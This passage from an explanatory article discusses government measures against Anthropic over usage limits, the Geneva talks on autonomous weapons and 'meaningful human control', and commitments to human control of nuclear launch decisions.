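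The government took what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against Anthropic. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon labelled it a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Neither interim ruling settled whether the government may punish a supplier for such a limit.

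Trump's June memorandum then applied the Pentagon's position to the whole industry. It requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, or disable or materially alter it without the government's approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies. They can grant exceptions for up to a year.

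Anthropic's limit applied to a kind of weapon that the Pentagon said it didn't want, and never covered decision support. The war with Iran began on 28 February, at the height of the dispute, and Claude was helping staff work through targets in Maven. Even if the company had won on every point, its terms would have allowed that work to continue.

### The Geneva talks

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers and some mines. Many of them want a standard of "meaningful human control", a phrase the campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. It broadly means that people should understand and limit a weapon enough to be responsible for what it attacks, but governments have never agreed on how much of either is enough.

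The United States prefers to talk about judgement rather than control. In a 2018 paper for the talks, its diplomats argued that an operator could control every function of a weapon and still use very little judgement, if the operator simply pressed a button to approve whatever the weapon recommended. The argument is good, and applies even better to target lists than to weapons, but it also suits a government that wants to use weapons without close control. Judgement and control can fail separately. A commander may judge a situation well at launch and then be unable to stop the drone when the situation changes, and an officer who is able to stop it may not know when to do so.

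The group's draft text uses both words, calling for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". "Context-appropriate" has much the same weakness as "appropriate levels", since each government can decide what its context allows. The group's practical measures are more useful, since they include limits that an inspector or a court could check. In a 2023 report, the group agreed that states must, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can attack and the duration, area and scale of its operation, and must train its operators.

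The convention's members met in November 2026 to decide what to do with the draft. They work by consensus, so any of the 128 states can block a decision. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that opposition from the United States and Russia prevented a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The members instead told the expert group to write "an international instrument" in 2027 and 2028. Governments will decide afterwards whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

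The American delegation favoured voluntary norms. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons, raised procedural objections, and cited an earlier paper in which it had asked for a balance between humanitarian concerns and defence. Russia also has a practical interest in the outcome. Ukrainian intelligence says that in 2025 Russia began using the V2U, a drone that can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator.

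Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. Most governments at the conference thought existing law was not written for automated targeting. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. That count probably overstates how many would sign a strict treaty, because being open to talks is a much weaker position than accepting a ban.

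The International Committee of the Red Cross said it regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. Since 2021 it has recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects people can't sufficiently predict. It would allow other autonomous weapons, with limits on their targets and on where and how long they operate. Under these proposals, militaries could keep Phalanx guns that fire at missiles but not sentry guns that fire at any person who crosses a line.

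Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". That is defensible, because the group must now produce an instrument by a set date. But the United States and Russia can still block a binding one in 2028. The states that want a treaty could write it elsewhere, as others did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. They would probably get stricter rules, but without the countries that matter most. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban, but it still made the mines harder to sell and more embarrassing to use.

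The draft concerns weapons that select and attack targets without a person's intervention, so it excludes decision-support systems, where an officer approves a list of targets. A government could therefore keep a weapon outside the future rules by adding someone to press "approve", even if that person spends only 20 seconds on each target. To prevent this, the experts would have to define how much information, time and freedom to refuse a person needs for the approval to count as intervention.

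### Human control of nuclear weapons

Governments have been more willing to make commitments about nuclear weapons. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States each committed to human control over the use of their nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping, meeting in Lima, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", the first such statement China had made with the United States.

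Neither side gave up much by making the promise, since neither leader is likely to want a machine that could start a nuclear war on its own. Compliance is also almost impossible to check, because satellite photographs of a missile silo can't show whether software or an officer passes on the launch order. The statement doesn't define human control or set a procedure for inspection. It may still be useful, because an official in either country who opposes automating a launch system can cite their leader's own words.

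American policy has since moved in both directions. A framework that accompanied Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI had barred agencies from removing a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. Trump's memorandum of June 2026 rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance" and did not replace the nuclear rule. The rescission doesn't show that the administration wants automatic launches, and a defence law passed in December 2024 still makes it American policy to require human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. The Senate committee's ban on using AI to make the decision on nuclear use would be firmer than any of these measures.

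The important loss was the word "informing", which covered the systems that tell a president an attack is coming. The Lima statement and the Senate text cover only the decision that follows. The committee also left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's 2 June proposal to ban the use of AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons. In 1983, Soviet warning software misidentified reflected sunlight as five missiles. If warning software made the same error but reported 200 missiles, and a president with ten minutes to decide ordered retaliation, the order would break neither the Lima statement nor the Senate's ban, because a person would have made the decision.
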